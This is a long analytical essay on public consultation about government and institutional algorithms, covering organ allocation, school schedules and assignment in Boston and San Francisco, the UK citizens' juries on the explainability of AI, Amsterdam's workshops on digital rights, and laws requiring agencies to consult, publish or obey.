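OPTN's board approved the lung score unanimously in December 2021, as UNOS's *Continuous distribution format provides a single, composite score for each match* reports. Early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026).

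### The federal pause

A ranking has no effect if hospitals and procurement organizations don't follow it. Sometimes a procurement organization skips people on the list and offers an organ to somebody further down. It may do so to avoid wasting an organ that is hard to place, but the patients it skips lose a chance the policy gave them.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, made correcting this practice a priority. In February 2025, HRSA (2025) ordered OPTN to submit a plan by the end of March, citing the health secretary's power to direct changes to OPTN's policies. That July, HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) argues that OPTN should review the known problems with its existing policies before developing new ones.

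In a September memo to OPTN's board, *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, Lynch (2025) put more emphasis on money, writing that the pause was mainly practical because OPTN had limited funds and several urgent safety problems. To resume the work, OPTN would need a plan to reduce out-of-sequence allocation of lungs and another to monitor the next organ that moved to the new system.

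### The emergency change to lung scores

In October 2025, HRSA reported that out-of-sequence allocation had risen after the lung score took effect in 2023. The score could plausibly have caused the increase, although the timing alone does not prove it. When distance counts for little, the candidates at the top of a list are spread across many distant hospitals, which makes it harder to arrange a transplant quickly.

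On 20 November, OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on nearness from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight by one-eighteenth. It also adopted a new scale for distance. The changes took effect in May 2026 and reverse the ranking of the two invented candidates.

| | Candidate A, 850 miles away | Candidate B, 40 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| Survival after transplant | 14.2 | 16.5 |
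| Nearness to the donor | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| New total | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Total before the change | 33.2 | 31.7 |

The weight on nearness rose from 10% to 15%, but B's advantage on nearness more than tripled, from 2.4 points to 8.8, because the new scale falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. For two candidates at 150 and 400 miles, the difference stayed at about 0.3 points. Someone who knew only the change in weight would miss most of this.

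### Did the board override its lung committee?

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, complained in a letter to HRSA and OPTN that the board had acted despite the lung committee's unanimous opposition and without engaging patients. Seventeen other patient organizations supported the letter. They feared more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among hard-to-match patients. The foundation adds in *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* that the committee members who opposed the change included transplant recipients.

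OPTN's (2025) summary of the board meeting largely supports the complaint about the committee. All the committee's members were uncomfortable with changing the score at that time, because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards its earlier level and they worried about unintended effects. But they also voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that a 15% weight with the new scale would be the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting at once. The board overruled the committee by changing the score, but followed its advice on how to do so. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a similar experience with Smart Check.

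The evidence about deaths is less clear. In the committee's simulations, deaths on the waiting list rose when nearness counted for more than 15%, which is a reason not to give it more weight than that. The chosen option avoided most of the harm to children and people with blood type O, though short patients remained at risk. But the committee had little time for modelling and met on the same day as the board.

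The government justifies the change as a way to improve compliance with the ranking. HRSA and OPTN expect shorter distances to make lungs easier to place, which would give procurement organizations fewer reasons to skip patients. Board members also discussed whether the recent drop in skipping would last once officials stopped watching so closely. These are serious points, because weights, including those the public chose, have less effect when organizations ignore the ranking. But OPTN says the change won't completely solve the problem, and a falling rate of skipped patients is a weak reason to forgo the usual consultation. The board may also have wanted to meet HRSA's conditions for resuming work on other organs, a subject that came up at the meeting.

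OPTN invited comments, due by 3 July 2026, only after the change had taken effect. The comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* include objections from patients, a transplant programme and procurement organizations. LifeLink of Georgia, a procurement organization, accepted the board's right to make the final decision but asked it to explain why it had not followed the committee's recommendation. Infinite Legacy, also a procurement organization, supported the aim of reducing out-of-sequence allocation but objected that efficiency should not come at the expense of medical urgency.

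Many of the patients' comments share the same wording. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026) offered a template that people could personalize and submit in under a minute. The foundation reports that nearly 350 people used its platform before the deadline. The number of comments is therefore a better measure of how well patients organized than of how many had separately reached the same view. There were still more comments than the 196 participants in the original exercise.

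The emergency rule expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it following the comments. The latest announcements on HRSA's OPTN news page in late November 2026 did not include a final vote. The public lacked some of the data needed to judge the change. OPTN (2026) reports that a board member asked in June for figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, and staff replied that they were still developing them.

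The pause on other organs was to last until OPTN finished correcting the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). Kidney allocation therefore still relies on categories, and the answers 431 people gave in 2022 have not yet changed who receives a kidney.

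## Surveyed preferences and school algorithms in Boston and San Francisco

OPTN asked people to compare goals before it could show them who would gain or lose. Boston's school district did much the same when it set out to change school start times. It surveyed thousands of parents and staff, and researchers then computed a citywide schedule. The Boston School Committee approved the plan on 6 December 2017, and the superintendent withdrew it 16 days later after protests.

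San Francisco's algorithm has assigned children to schools since 2011, using lists of schools that families submit. Most families get a school they asked for, yet the school board voted in 2018, 2020 and 2026 to replace the algorithm.

### What Boston asked

A school bus can serve two schools in one morning if the second starts later than the first, so Boston staggers its start times. A 1990 policy put schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and told the district to rotate them every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, according to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019). The three Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers, who designed a new schedule for Boston, cite studies linking early starts to depression and car accidents among teenagers.

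In the 2016–17 school year, Boston Public Schools asked parents and staff to rate 11 start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 ("strongly dislike") to 7 ("strongly like"). *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the district's slide deck, reports responses from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Those parents had about 7,500 children in the district, roughly 13% of its 56,000 students. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students.

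Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but parents disagreed even within a school. At one large elementary school, 76 parents answered, and each listed time had at least one supporter and one opponent.

The researchers combined the answers into a preference score, counting parents twice as much as staff. They scaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. This scaling corrected for people who rate everything high or low, but it also hid how strongly people disliked a time. A parent whose ratings ran from 7 for 8:30 down to 6 for 7:15 would get the same scores for those two times, 1 and 0, as a parent whose ratings ran from 7 down to 1.

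Raising the average score by one point could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district concluded that the average meant little when every time had critics at every school, and it turned to broader goals. From its meetings and other consultations it drew four:

- have more high school students start after 8:00
- have fewer elementary students finish after 4:00 in the afternoon
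- give priority to schools with many special education students
- spend the savings from buses on classrooms

It also wanted to pursue all four equitably. Superintendent Tommy Chang said of later high school starts, "that's what the community has asked for", according to Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*.

### From four goals to a schedule

The model chooses a time t for every school S so as to make this total as small as possible:

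total = Σₖ wₖ × [ Σ cₖ(S, t) + Σ cₖ(S, t, S′, t′) ]

The district sets a weight wₖ for each goal k. The first sum adds up penalties for single schools, such as a high school that starts before 8:00. The second adds up penalties for pairs of schools, such as two schools that can't share buses because their times are too close. Every school must get exactly one time from a permitted list. Boston also barred large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time, because crowds at public transport stops could be unsafe. There are too many possible schedules to check them all, so the software repeatedly changes the times of a few schools and keeps any improvement.

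A hypothetical district shows how much the choice of penalties can affect an algorithm's schedule. It has a high school that starts at 7:30 and an elementary school that starts at 8:30, with 100 students each. The district needs four buses if the schools start at different times and eight if they start at the same time. Each high school student who starts before 8:00 adds 1 penalty point, and each bus adds 20.

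| High school | Elementary school | Early high school students | Buses | Total | Total with 1 point per child moved earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | 8:30 (current) | 100 | 4 | 180 | 180 |
| 8:30 | 7:30 | 0 | 4 | 80 | 180 |
| 8:30 | 8:30 | 0 | 8 | 160 | 160 |
| 7:30 | 7:30 | 100 | 8 | 260 | 360 |

Under the original total, the district should swap the two schools' start times. If it also counts each child who has to start earlier than before, it should start both schools at 8:30 and pay for four more buses.

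Boston's four goals had a similar gap, since none of them directly discouraged very early starts for young children. An elementary school that opens at 7:15 easily finishes before 4:00. Bertsimas and colleagues had explored a penalty for moving a school away from its current time. If the final schedule included that penalty, its weight was too small to stop 105 of the city's 125 schools from getting new times.

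### Sixteen days in December

The plan did well on the measures it was designed to improve. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 a.m. would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%. The district also expected to move up to $18 million into classrooms.

Parents saw the list of new start times on 7 December, the night after the vote. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that the Henderson School in Dorchester would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Some elementary schools would start about two hours earlier, according to CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*. Schools that start earlier also finish earlier, which means more hours of childcare in the afternoon. QUEST, a parent group, quoted an estimate that after-school care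 for two children already cost over $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

On 22 December, Chang withdrew the schedule. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*, that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The survey covered which start times people preferred but not how much a change would disrupt their lives, so he could not have foreseen the problem from its results. A mother might prefer 8:00 in principle but have arranged her job and a second child's school around 9:30. The district had at least one hint of this, since its own slides quote a teacher at a late-starting school who wrote "please don't change us".

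The survey also asked people only about their own start times, not whether an elementary school should open at 7:15 so that teenagers elsewhere could sleep later. People could therefore support later high school starts without knowing that their own child might have to start earlier.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on interactive scheduling tools, attributes the failure to people feeling excluded. That explanation is only partly convincing, since the district had held 17 events and surveyed almost 8,500 people. However, people could not respond to their own school's new time until the committee had voted.

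### The case against the old schedule

The designers' best defence is that the existing start times were also unequal. Elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time, and disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Chang told a mostly white group of parents that 10% of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 27% of Latino and 31% of Black students, according to GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). Under the new schedule, just under half of each group would start before 8:00.

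That comes close to statistical parity, but the plan reached it by giving every group more early starts. QUEST asked whether sharing hardship equally makes a good plan. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. This could be true even if early starts were spread equally, because some parents can pay for childcare or change their hours and others can't.

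Dropping the plan also favored some families over others, because it left the old inequalities in place. Families who did well under the old start times had the most to lose from a change, and they may have found it easier to protest.

Bertsimas and colleagues replied that the district could add the families' objections to the model as further goals. This is mathematically possible, but the district first has to learn what the objections are. Chang promised to develop another plan with parents. In January 2019, the designers wrote that the district was still gathering comments and reviewing the start times.

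Two of the three designers later tried a different approach in San Francisco, building tools that let principals, parents and administrators look through workable schedules, see what each would cost and revise their requests. The city changed start times at all 133 schools in 2021, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). The two cities differ in too many ways to credit the tools alone, but people in San Francisco could at least react to real schedules before they were final.

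### How San Francisco matches children to schools

San Francisco's assignment algorithm relies on preferences far more directly. A family can list any number of the city's public schools in order of preference. At elementary schools with too many applicants, siblings of current students come first, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores.

The method is a variant of one called top trading cycles. Suppose Ana has priority at Oak School but prefers Elm, and Ben has priority at Elm but prefers Oak. The algorithm swaps their places, then looks for further trades, including trades among three or more children, until none remain. The resulting assignment can't give any child a school higher on their list without giving another child one lower on theirs. A family also can't get a better result by misstating its preferences.

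The algorithm's objective is therefore to satisfy the lists, but the district's first stated goal was to reverse racial isolation and stop concentrating disadvantaged students in the same schools.

In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) compared the designers' assumptions with families' experience. They interviewed 13 parents, read 12 online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

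| The design assumed that | Parents found that |
|---|---|
| Families would understand the procedure, trust it and list schools honestly | None of the 13 felt they clearly understood it, and other parents gave conflicting tips on how many schools to list |
| Every family could take part equally | Visiting schools was "like a full time job", and some schools were too hard to reach |
| Families would judge school quality accurately, so competition would improve schools | Many relied on other parents' opinions, and stereotypes affected which schools were popular |
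| Schools would have room for siblings and neighbours | Some schools could not hold all the children in their own area |

The application data show why the share of children who get their first choice can be a misleading measure. Of the children with priority because of where they lived, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others, so they did very well by the algorithm's standard. But at the schools they enrolled in, an average of 45% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57% at the schools other children attended. The priority did help, since the figure for their neighbourhood schools was about 32%.

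Families choose only among the schools they know about and can get to. One parent without a car rejected a school because getting there meant taking a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill. That would appear on her list as a preference. Families' lists also differed by race and income, so an algorithm that followed them faithfully would produce segregated schools.

The interviews are weaker evidence about the families the priority was meant to help. All 12 parents who gave their background lived in a household with a college graduate, only one reported a low income, and none identified as Black. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The application data cover a much wider group, but they can't show why families chose as they did.

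### Three votes to replace the algorithm

In December 2018, San Francisco's school board voted to design a new school assignment system because segregation had increased since 2011 and many parents were unhappy. In the consultation that followed, families said they would prefer a school near home, all else equal. But many did not think all else was equal, and many Black and Latino families feared that a system based on distance would harm those with the least, according to *Community Engagement*, a summary by the San Francisco Unified School District.

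In its second vote, in December 2020, the board approved zones containing several schools each. Families would choose only among the schools in their zone. The board did not say where the boundaries would go. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, describes how their team at Stanford University tried to draw them. No map could meet all the district's ideal conditions. In simulations, six or seven large zones reduced the number of high-poverty schools, while 18 small ones let many more children attend a school within half a mile. The district postponed the zones in April 2025 and later dropped them.

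The third vote, on 13 October 2026, was between two plans that both guarantee a place at a neighbourhood school. Option B would also let families apply to other schools across the city, while Option C would limit those applications to special programmes, such as language immersion. Maxwell (2026) reported in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* that, in a district survey of 2,725 families, 71% favoured Option B and 48% supported Option C. The figures add up to more than 100%, so families could evidently support both.

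The board chose Option C by 5 votes to 2. Members in favour argued that citywide choice rewards families with the time to use it and draws students away from schools in poorer areas (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). This fits what Robertson and colleagues found about unequal participation. But about 75% of the children with area priority in 2017 used it to enrol outside the areas with the lowest scores, and Option C would remove much of that opportunity.

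### Asking before the map exists

The San Francisco survey had the same weakness as Boston's, because families rated a guaranteed place at a neighbourhood school before they could know which school it would be. The district still has to draw the boundaries and does not expect families to learn their school until spring 2027. Parents who like the idea of a local school may feel differently about the one they are assigned. *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that parents already expect to dislike the replacement more than the current system.

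San Francisco has one safeguard that Boston lacked. The October decision only set a direction, and the board will take its final vote on 13 April 2027, after months of meetings with families (SFUSD, 2026). The current algorithm would stay in use until the new system starts in the 2028–29 school year. Families can test the plan properly at these meetings only if they have the boundaries in time to discuss them.

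Early surveys still help officials learn what people care about. Boston officials learned that parents disliked late dismissals and wanted savings to go to classrooms. But the timing of a question can matter as much as its wording did in the child welfare studies, and support for a goal is not consent to a particular schedule. Officials need to ask again before voting, once each family can see its own likely result.

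Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues propose doing this repeatedly. The software draws a map, people say what is wrong with it, and the software draws another under revised conditions. The conditions for the San Francisco maps, however, came from work with district staff. Families would also need to see results for the whole city, since a parent who sees only the change at one school has little reason to accept a loss that helps children elsewhere.

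## Who is asked and what obliges a government to answer

Boston's school district asked parents and staff across the city about start times, but fewer people answered at schools with more disadvantaged students. How officials recruit participants affects the answers they get. The law determines what officials must then do with those answers. Most rules for government algorithms require agencies to assess their systems, publish information about them or listen to the public, and few let anyone outside the agency refuse a system.

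### Four ways of choosing participants

| Method | Example | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | OPTN's surveys on organ allocation | People who never hear about it or have no time |
| Seats for interest groups | Amsterdam's Participation Council | People who belong to no organization |
| Random selection | A citizens' jury chosen by lottery | Small groups, including those the algorithm affects most |
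| Targeted recruitment | Stapleton and colleagues' workshops with parents | People outside the recruiters' networks |

The choice of whom to ask can decide the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a welfare office asks whether finding 40 more cases is worth 110 more needless investigations. In its city, 5% of residents receive benefits. Of these, 20% would accept the trade, compared with 60% of everyone else. A majority vote of all residents would approve the trade, with 58% in favor, but a vote of recipients alone would reject it.

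| Panel | Expected support |
|---|---|
| Residents chosen at random | 58% |
| Half benefit recipients, half other residents | 40% |
| Benefit recipients only | 20% |

The first panel would probably lower the cut-off, and the other two would probably refuse. There is a case for each panel, since all residents pay for the benefits but only applicants face investigation. Choosing the panel is therefore also a value judgment, and the office usually makes it alone.

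An open invitation costs little to run and brings in objections that officials had not thought of. But it is a poor way to measure how common an opinion is, because people with a professional interest are more likely to reply. For example, hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants in OPTN's kidney survey.

Members of a standing body have time to learn how a model works, and they can question its developers more than once. But the agency often decides which groups get seats. Officials can also dismiss the members as unrepresentative, or as too emotional, as the manager of Amsterdam's pilot did with the Participation Council.

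Random selection gives every resident the same chance of taking part. Delgado and colleagues trace the method to deliberation theory, whose supporters want a small group to reflect the range of views in the population and then discuss the evidence. But a small group can leave out a minority. If 5% of residents receive benefits, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. An agency can avoid this by reserving seats for recipients or drawing a second panel from its own list of applicants.

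Targeted recruitment starts with people the other methods miss. According to Delgado and colleagues, practitioners of participatory design seek out marginalized people whom a decision will affect. But the recruiters' contacts can skew who takes part, as they probably did in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops.

Delgado and colleagues found that developers short of time or money relied on human or algorithmic proxies instead of the people concerned. They also cite researchers who use language models to generate imitation interview data. A proxy can't report a problem that nobody has recorded yet, such as a confusing question on a benefits form.

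### The UK citizens' juries of 2019

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the systems less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and a patient safety research centre commissioned the juries. The ICO was working with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, on guidance about explaining AI decisions.

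*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the juries. Each had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 plus £25 for expenses. The Jefferson Center, which helped to run the juries, describes the recruitment as "random selection", but van der Veer and colleagues report that the organizers advertised, mostly on a job website, and chose 36 people from 451 applications. They selected jurors to roughly match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match the views on automated decisions found in a national survey. This matching corrects for some of the bias in an open invitation, but everyone on the juries had still volunteered.

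On the first two days, the jurors heard from experts on the law and on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, including an advocate for each. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. The jurors then considered four situations and voted for one of three imaginary systems in each. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) reports that system A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, system B was 85% accurate and gave a partial one, and system C was 95% accurate and gave none.

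| Decision | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and keep kidneys from being wasted. They noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnose a stroke. In the other two cases, jurors wanted people to be able to challenge a decision or improve their chances next time. They also worried more about biased data than in the medical cases.

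One juror said of the kidney decision, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That applies to the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who is passed over has more reason to want an explanation. The patients who opposed OPTN's 2007 plan could do so only because OPTN had explained how it would rank them.

The jurors also heard from different witnesses, which may explain part of the contrast. In the medical cases, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who had had strokes. In the other cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the votes.

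The choice was partly artificial. System A would make 250 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and system C only 50, but a simple model is sometimes almost as accurate as a complex one. The ICO accepted that some experts consider the trade-off a false dichotomy, and said it had simplified the question to give jurors a clear choice. The votes therefore don't show what jurors would have chosen if a full explanation had reduced accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

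The two juries also disagreed about job applicants, although they followed the same programme. Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six choosing each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. A single jury's vote on a contested question is therefore an unreliable guide to national opinion. The kidney result is much firmer, since 33 of the 36 jurors agreed.

Van der Veer and colleagues say the juries' findings informed guidance in which the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute tell organizations to consider the context when they explain a decision. No juror had concluded that every AI decision needs an explanation. The ICO also consulted industry, however, and kept control of the text. The jurors' recommendations did not bind any hospital, employer or police force, and the scenarios did not give jurors the option of doing without AI.

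### Amsterdam's survey and workshops on digital rights

Amsterdam tried to combine broad consultation with targeted recruitment. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich worked with the city and the Digital Rights House, a local initiative, to ask residents about personal data and AI. Fontes and Jansen (2025) report the results in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*. An online survey drew 331 complete responses, and 30 people, mainly older residents and representatives of youth organizations, attended workshops. The workshops took place in September 2023, after the Smart Check pilot and before the city dropped the model, but they did not cover welfare.

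Workshop participants first filled in the survey and could change their answers during the discussion. They then worked out the conditions under which they would accept three systems: air quality monitoring, digital identity checks on public transport and video surveillance. For each, they discussed what data the city would collect, who would benefit, whether to compensate people and what safeguards to require.

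Between 94% and 96% of respondents accepted air quality sensors in public spaces, while most rejected facial recognition and AI surveillance in residential areas. Workshop participants also opposed sensors in private or semi-private spaces and systems that predict crime for the police, whatever the benefits. They also rejected payments for accepting a technology, which they thought could be discriminatory. Knowing that a system was lawful did little to reassure people, who cared more about consent and whether they trusted the organization holding the data.

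The survey gave a rough idea of how common a view was, and the workshops showed the reasons and conditions behind it. But Fontes and Jansen admit that the 331 respondents did not fully represent the city. The problem was who answered, since a random sample of that size would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The workshops could not correct this, because they added the views of only a few groups.

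Fontes and Jansen do not name any decision that the city changed as a result. They write that participation has much more effect when officials tie it to a specific policy. According to evaluations they cite, Amsterdam's earlier efforts often came late and served "primarily consultative or legitimizing purposes".

### Is it participation or publicity?

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization takes credit for involving people without giving them real influence. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels images for a model, for instance, participates through work but has no say in the model's purpose.

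Birhane and colleagues (2022) distinguish three aims of participation in *Power to the People?*: improving an algorithm's performance, improving its design process, and letting a community explore what it wants. An agency can achieve the first without giving up any control. For example, benefit recipients who correct errors in a fraud model's data may improve the model without gaining any say in whether the agency should use it.

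Delgado and colleagues describe a related criticism that some design researchers call "pseudo-participation", in which people can only choose among or evaluate options that somebody else has set. The UK juries partly fit, since the organizers wrote all three options. Yet the jurors' answers challenged a common view among professionals. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, although they were not asked to give up accuracy for it.

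Defenders of limited consultation can reply that it still changes designs. Amsterdam stopped using age after the Participation Council objected, and OPTN abandoned its plan to rank patients by life years gained. An agency that waited until it could share power fully might never ask anyone. But a design change alone does not show that the public had influence, because an agency that wanted only good publicity would also accept a few suggestions, especially ones that were easy to adopt.

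Several kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- **The plan before anyone was asked.** If an agency publishes its intended target, weights and cut-off first, outsiders can see what changed. Without this record, it can credit the public with a change it would have made anyway, as Amsterdam may have done with age.
- **Earlier commitments.** A signed contract or a fixed launch date suggests that the agency had already decided whether to use the system.
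- **The cost of the changes.** An agency that accepts a delay, a less accurate model or a lower saving has given something up. One that rewrites a leaflet has not.
- **Reasons for saying no.** Officials who took advice seriously should be able to explain why they rejected it, with figures if the objection was about numbers.

Officials may reject advice for good reasons, so a single project may not show whether consultation could have changed the decision. A pattern across many projects is stronger evidence. If a government consulted people on 50 systems and never dropped a system or changed what one predicted, its consultations probably could not affect those choices.

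### Duties to ask, publish, respond and obey

A law can require an agency to ask people for their views, to publish information about a system, to respond to what people say, or to obey someone else's decision. These duties are separate, so a law may require an agency to publish a long assessment but not to ask anyone about it.

| Rule | Ask? | Publish? | Respond? | Obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Must offer a way to give feedback, "where appropriate" | List of AI uses and summaries of waivers | Must use feedback to inform decisions, but need not reply | No |
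| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | No general duty | Results of an impact assessment | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No, only a suggestion | Summary of an assessment, with exceptions | No | No |
| Dutch Participation Act, Article 47 | Yes, on welfare policy | No specific duty for algorithms | Depends on the city's own rules | No |
| Seattle and Oakland surveillance ordinances | Yes, through public meetings | Report on the technology | The elected council must decide | Yes, departments must obey the council |

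#### The US federal memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. In 2024, under President Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced those rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

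| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Agencies "must consult affected communities" | Agencies "must provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback" |
| Steps to seek input | Required, with a choice of methods | Recommended |
| If feedback leads the agency to conclude that the AI does more harm than good | It should not use the AI | No matching rule |
| Telling people about an adverse decision that used AI | Required, with exceptions | Not among the minimum practices |
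| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |

OMB kept much of the structure, including the chief AI officers, the agency governance boards and the public lists of AI uses, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies must still use feedback to inform their decisions. OMB also kept five of its six suggested ways of collecting feedback, including public hearings and requests for comments, but dropped outreach to federal employee groups and unions.

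The change from consulting to providing an option still matters because an agency has to find people to consult them, but it can provide an option by putting a form on its website. The "end users" of a fraud detection model may be the investigators who see its scores, not the people it scores. Applicants who don't know that a model exists have no reason to look for the form. M-24-10 partly dealt with this by requiring agencies to tell people about adverse decisions.

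M-24-10 also contained advice for cases like Smart Check. OMB recognized that an agency can't sensibly consult a person it is investigating for fraud, but suggested that it might consult a representative group instead. M-25-21 omits this advice.

Neither OMB memo requires agencies to ask the public what a model should predict, though both give guidance on that choice. In M-24-10, OMB advised agencies to use a target variable that they can measure reliably and that adequately represents the outcome they want. In M-25-21, it tells them to base impact assessments on "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes".

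The feedback duty applies only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it detects benefit fraud or helps decide who is eligible for benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires them to report each high-impact use individually.

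There are two main exceptions to the duty. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although people should be able to opt in and out when possible. An American agency might therefore run a trial like Amsterdam's on real applicants without first asking for feedback. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

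Agencies have since tested these limits. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies that some uses of AI to evaluate job applicants probably don't need the extra safeguards. OMB lists applicant screening as presumptively high-impact, but only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The Department of Homeland Security went further in October 2026. Its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including a ban on a particular use, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

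M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. It does not cover Allegheny County's AFST or the school districts in Boston and San Francisco, so people there depend on state and local rules.

#### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment "prior to the production" of a system and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards are required, such as outside review and a final decision by a human for the systems with the greatest impact. It includes questions about consultation, but a department can answer that it did not consult the people affected and still go ahead.

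Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies "shall perform an assessment" of the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, including those that decide who is eligible for benefits. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the possible harms and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. They send the results to a regulator, and a summary goes into an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, adds that public bodies "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups.

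The Act originally set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like those used to assess benefits.

Both assessments could make consultation more useful, because people can object to a cut-off or an input only if they know about it. But the agency that wants the system writes the published assessment. If nobody asks benefit recipients what could go wrong, the agency may leave out harms that only they would recognize.

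#### The Dutch duty to involve welfare recipients

Article 47 of the Participation Act, the Dutch national welfare law, requires every city council to make rules for involving benefit recipients or their representatives. They must be able to advise on ordinances and policy proposals at an early stage, whether or not officials have asked for advice. The city must also give them the support and information they need, but Amsterdam's executive can still reject their advice.

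It is less clear when a model counts as policy. In *Data governance and citizen participation in the digital welfare state*, van Zoonen (2020) observes that Dutch cities described data projects in terms of precision and efficiency, as if they only carried out existing policy. An official who sees a model that way may not think to consult anyone. Van Zoonen found that these projects developed almost entirely out of public view and without a clear democratic mandate, although she thought the civil servants involved wanted to do good.

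The advisory councils did not always ask either. Before the 2018 local elections, their umbrella organization suggested 15 policy areas where they might have influence, and none concerned data, algorithms or privacy. The councils have the right to give unsolicited advice, but it is of little use when they don't know there is something to advise on. Amsterdam therefore did more than many cities when it took Smart Check to the Participation Council.

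### Giving somebody the power to refuse

Ordinances passed in Seattle and Oakland in 2017 and 2018 require city departments to publish a report on a surveillance technology and get the elected council's approval before they acquire or use it. Seattle also requires public meetings. In Oakland, a Privacy Advisory Commission of residents reviews each proposal in public and makes a recommendation. Oakland's council must consider the recommendation and decide whether the technology's benefits outweigh its costs, but it can overrule the commission.

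Under these laws, residents can advise, but the politicians they elect decide by vote. The laws cover surveillance tools, such as cameras that read licence plates, so they might not apply to a model that ranks benefit applications. Amsterdam's city council had no such vote on the Smart Check pilot.

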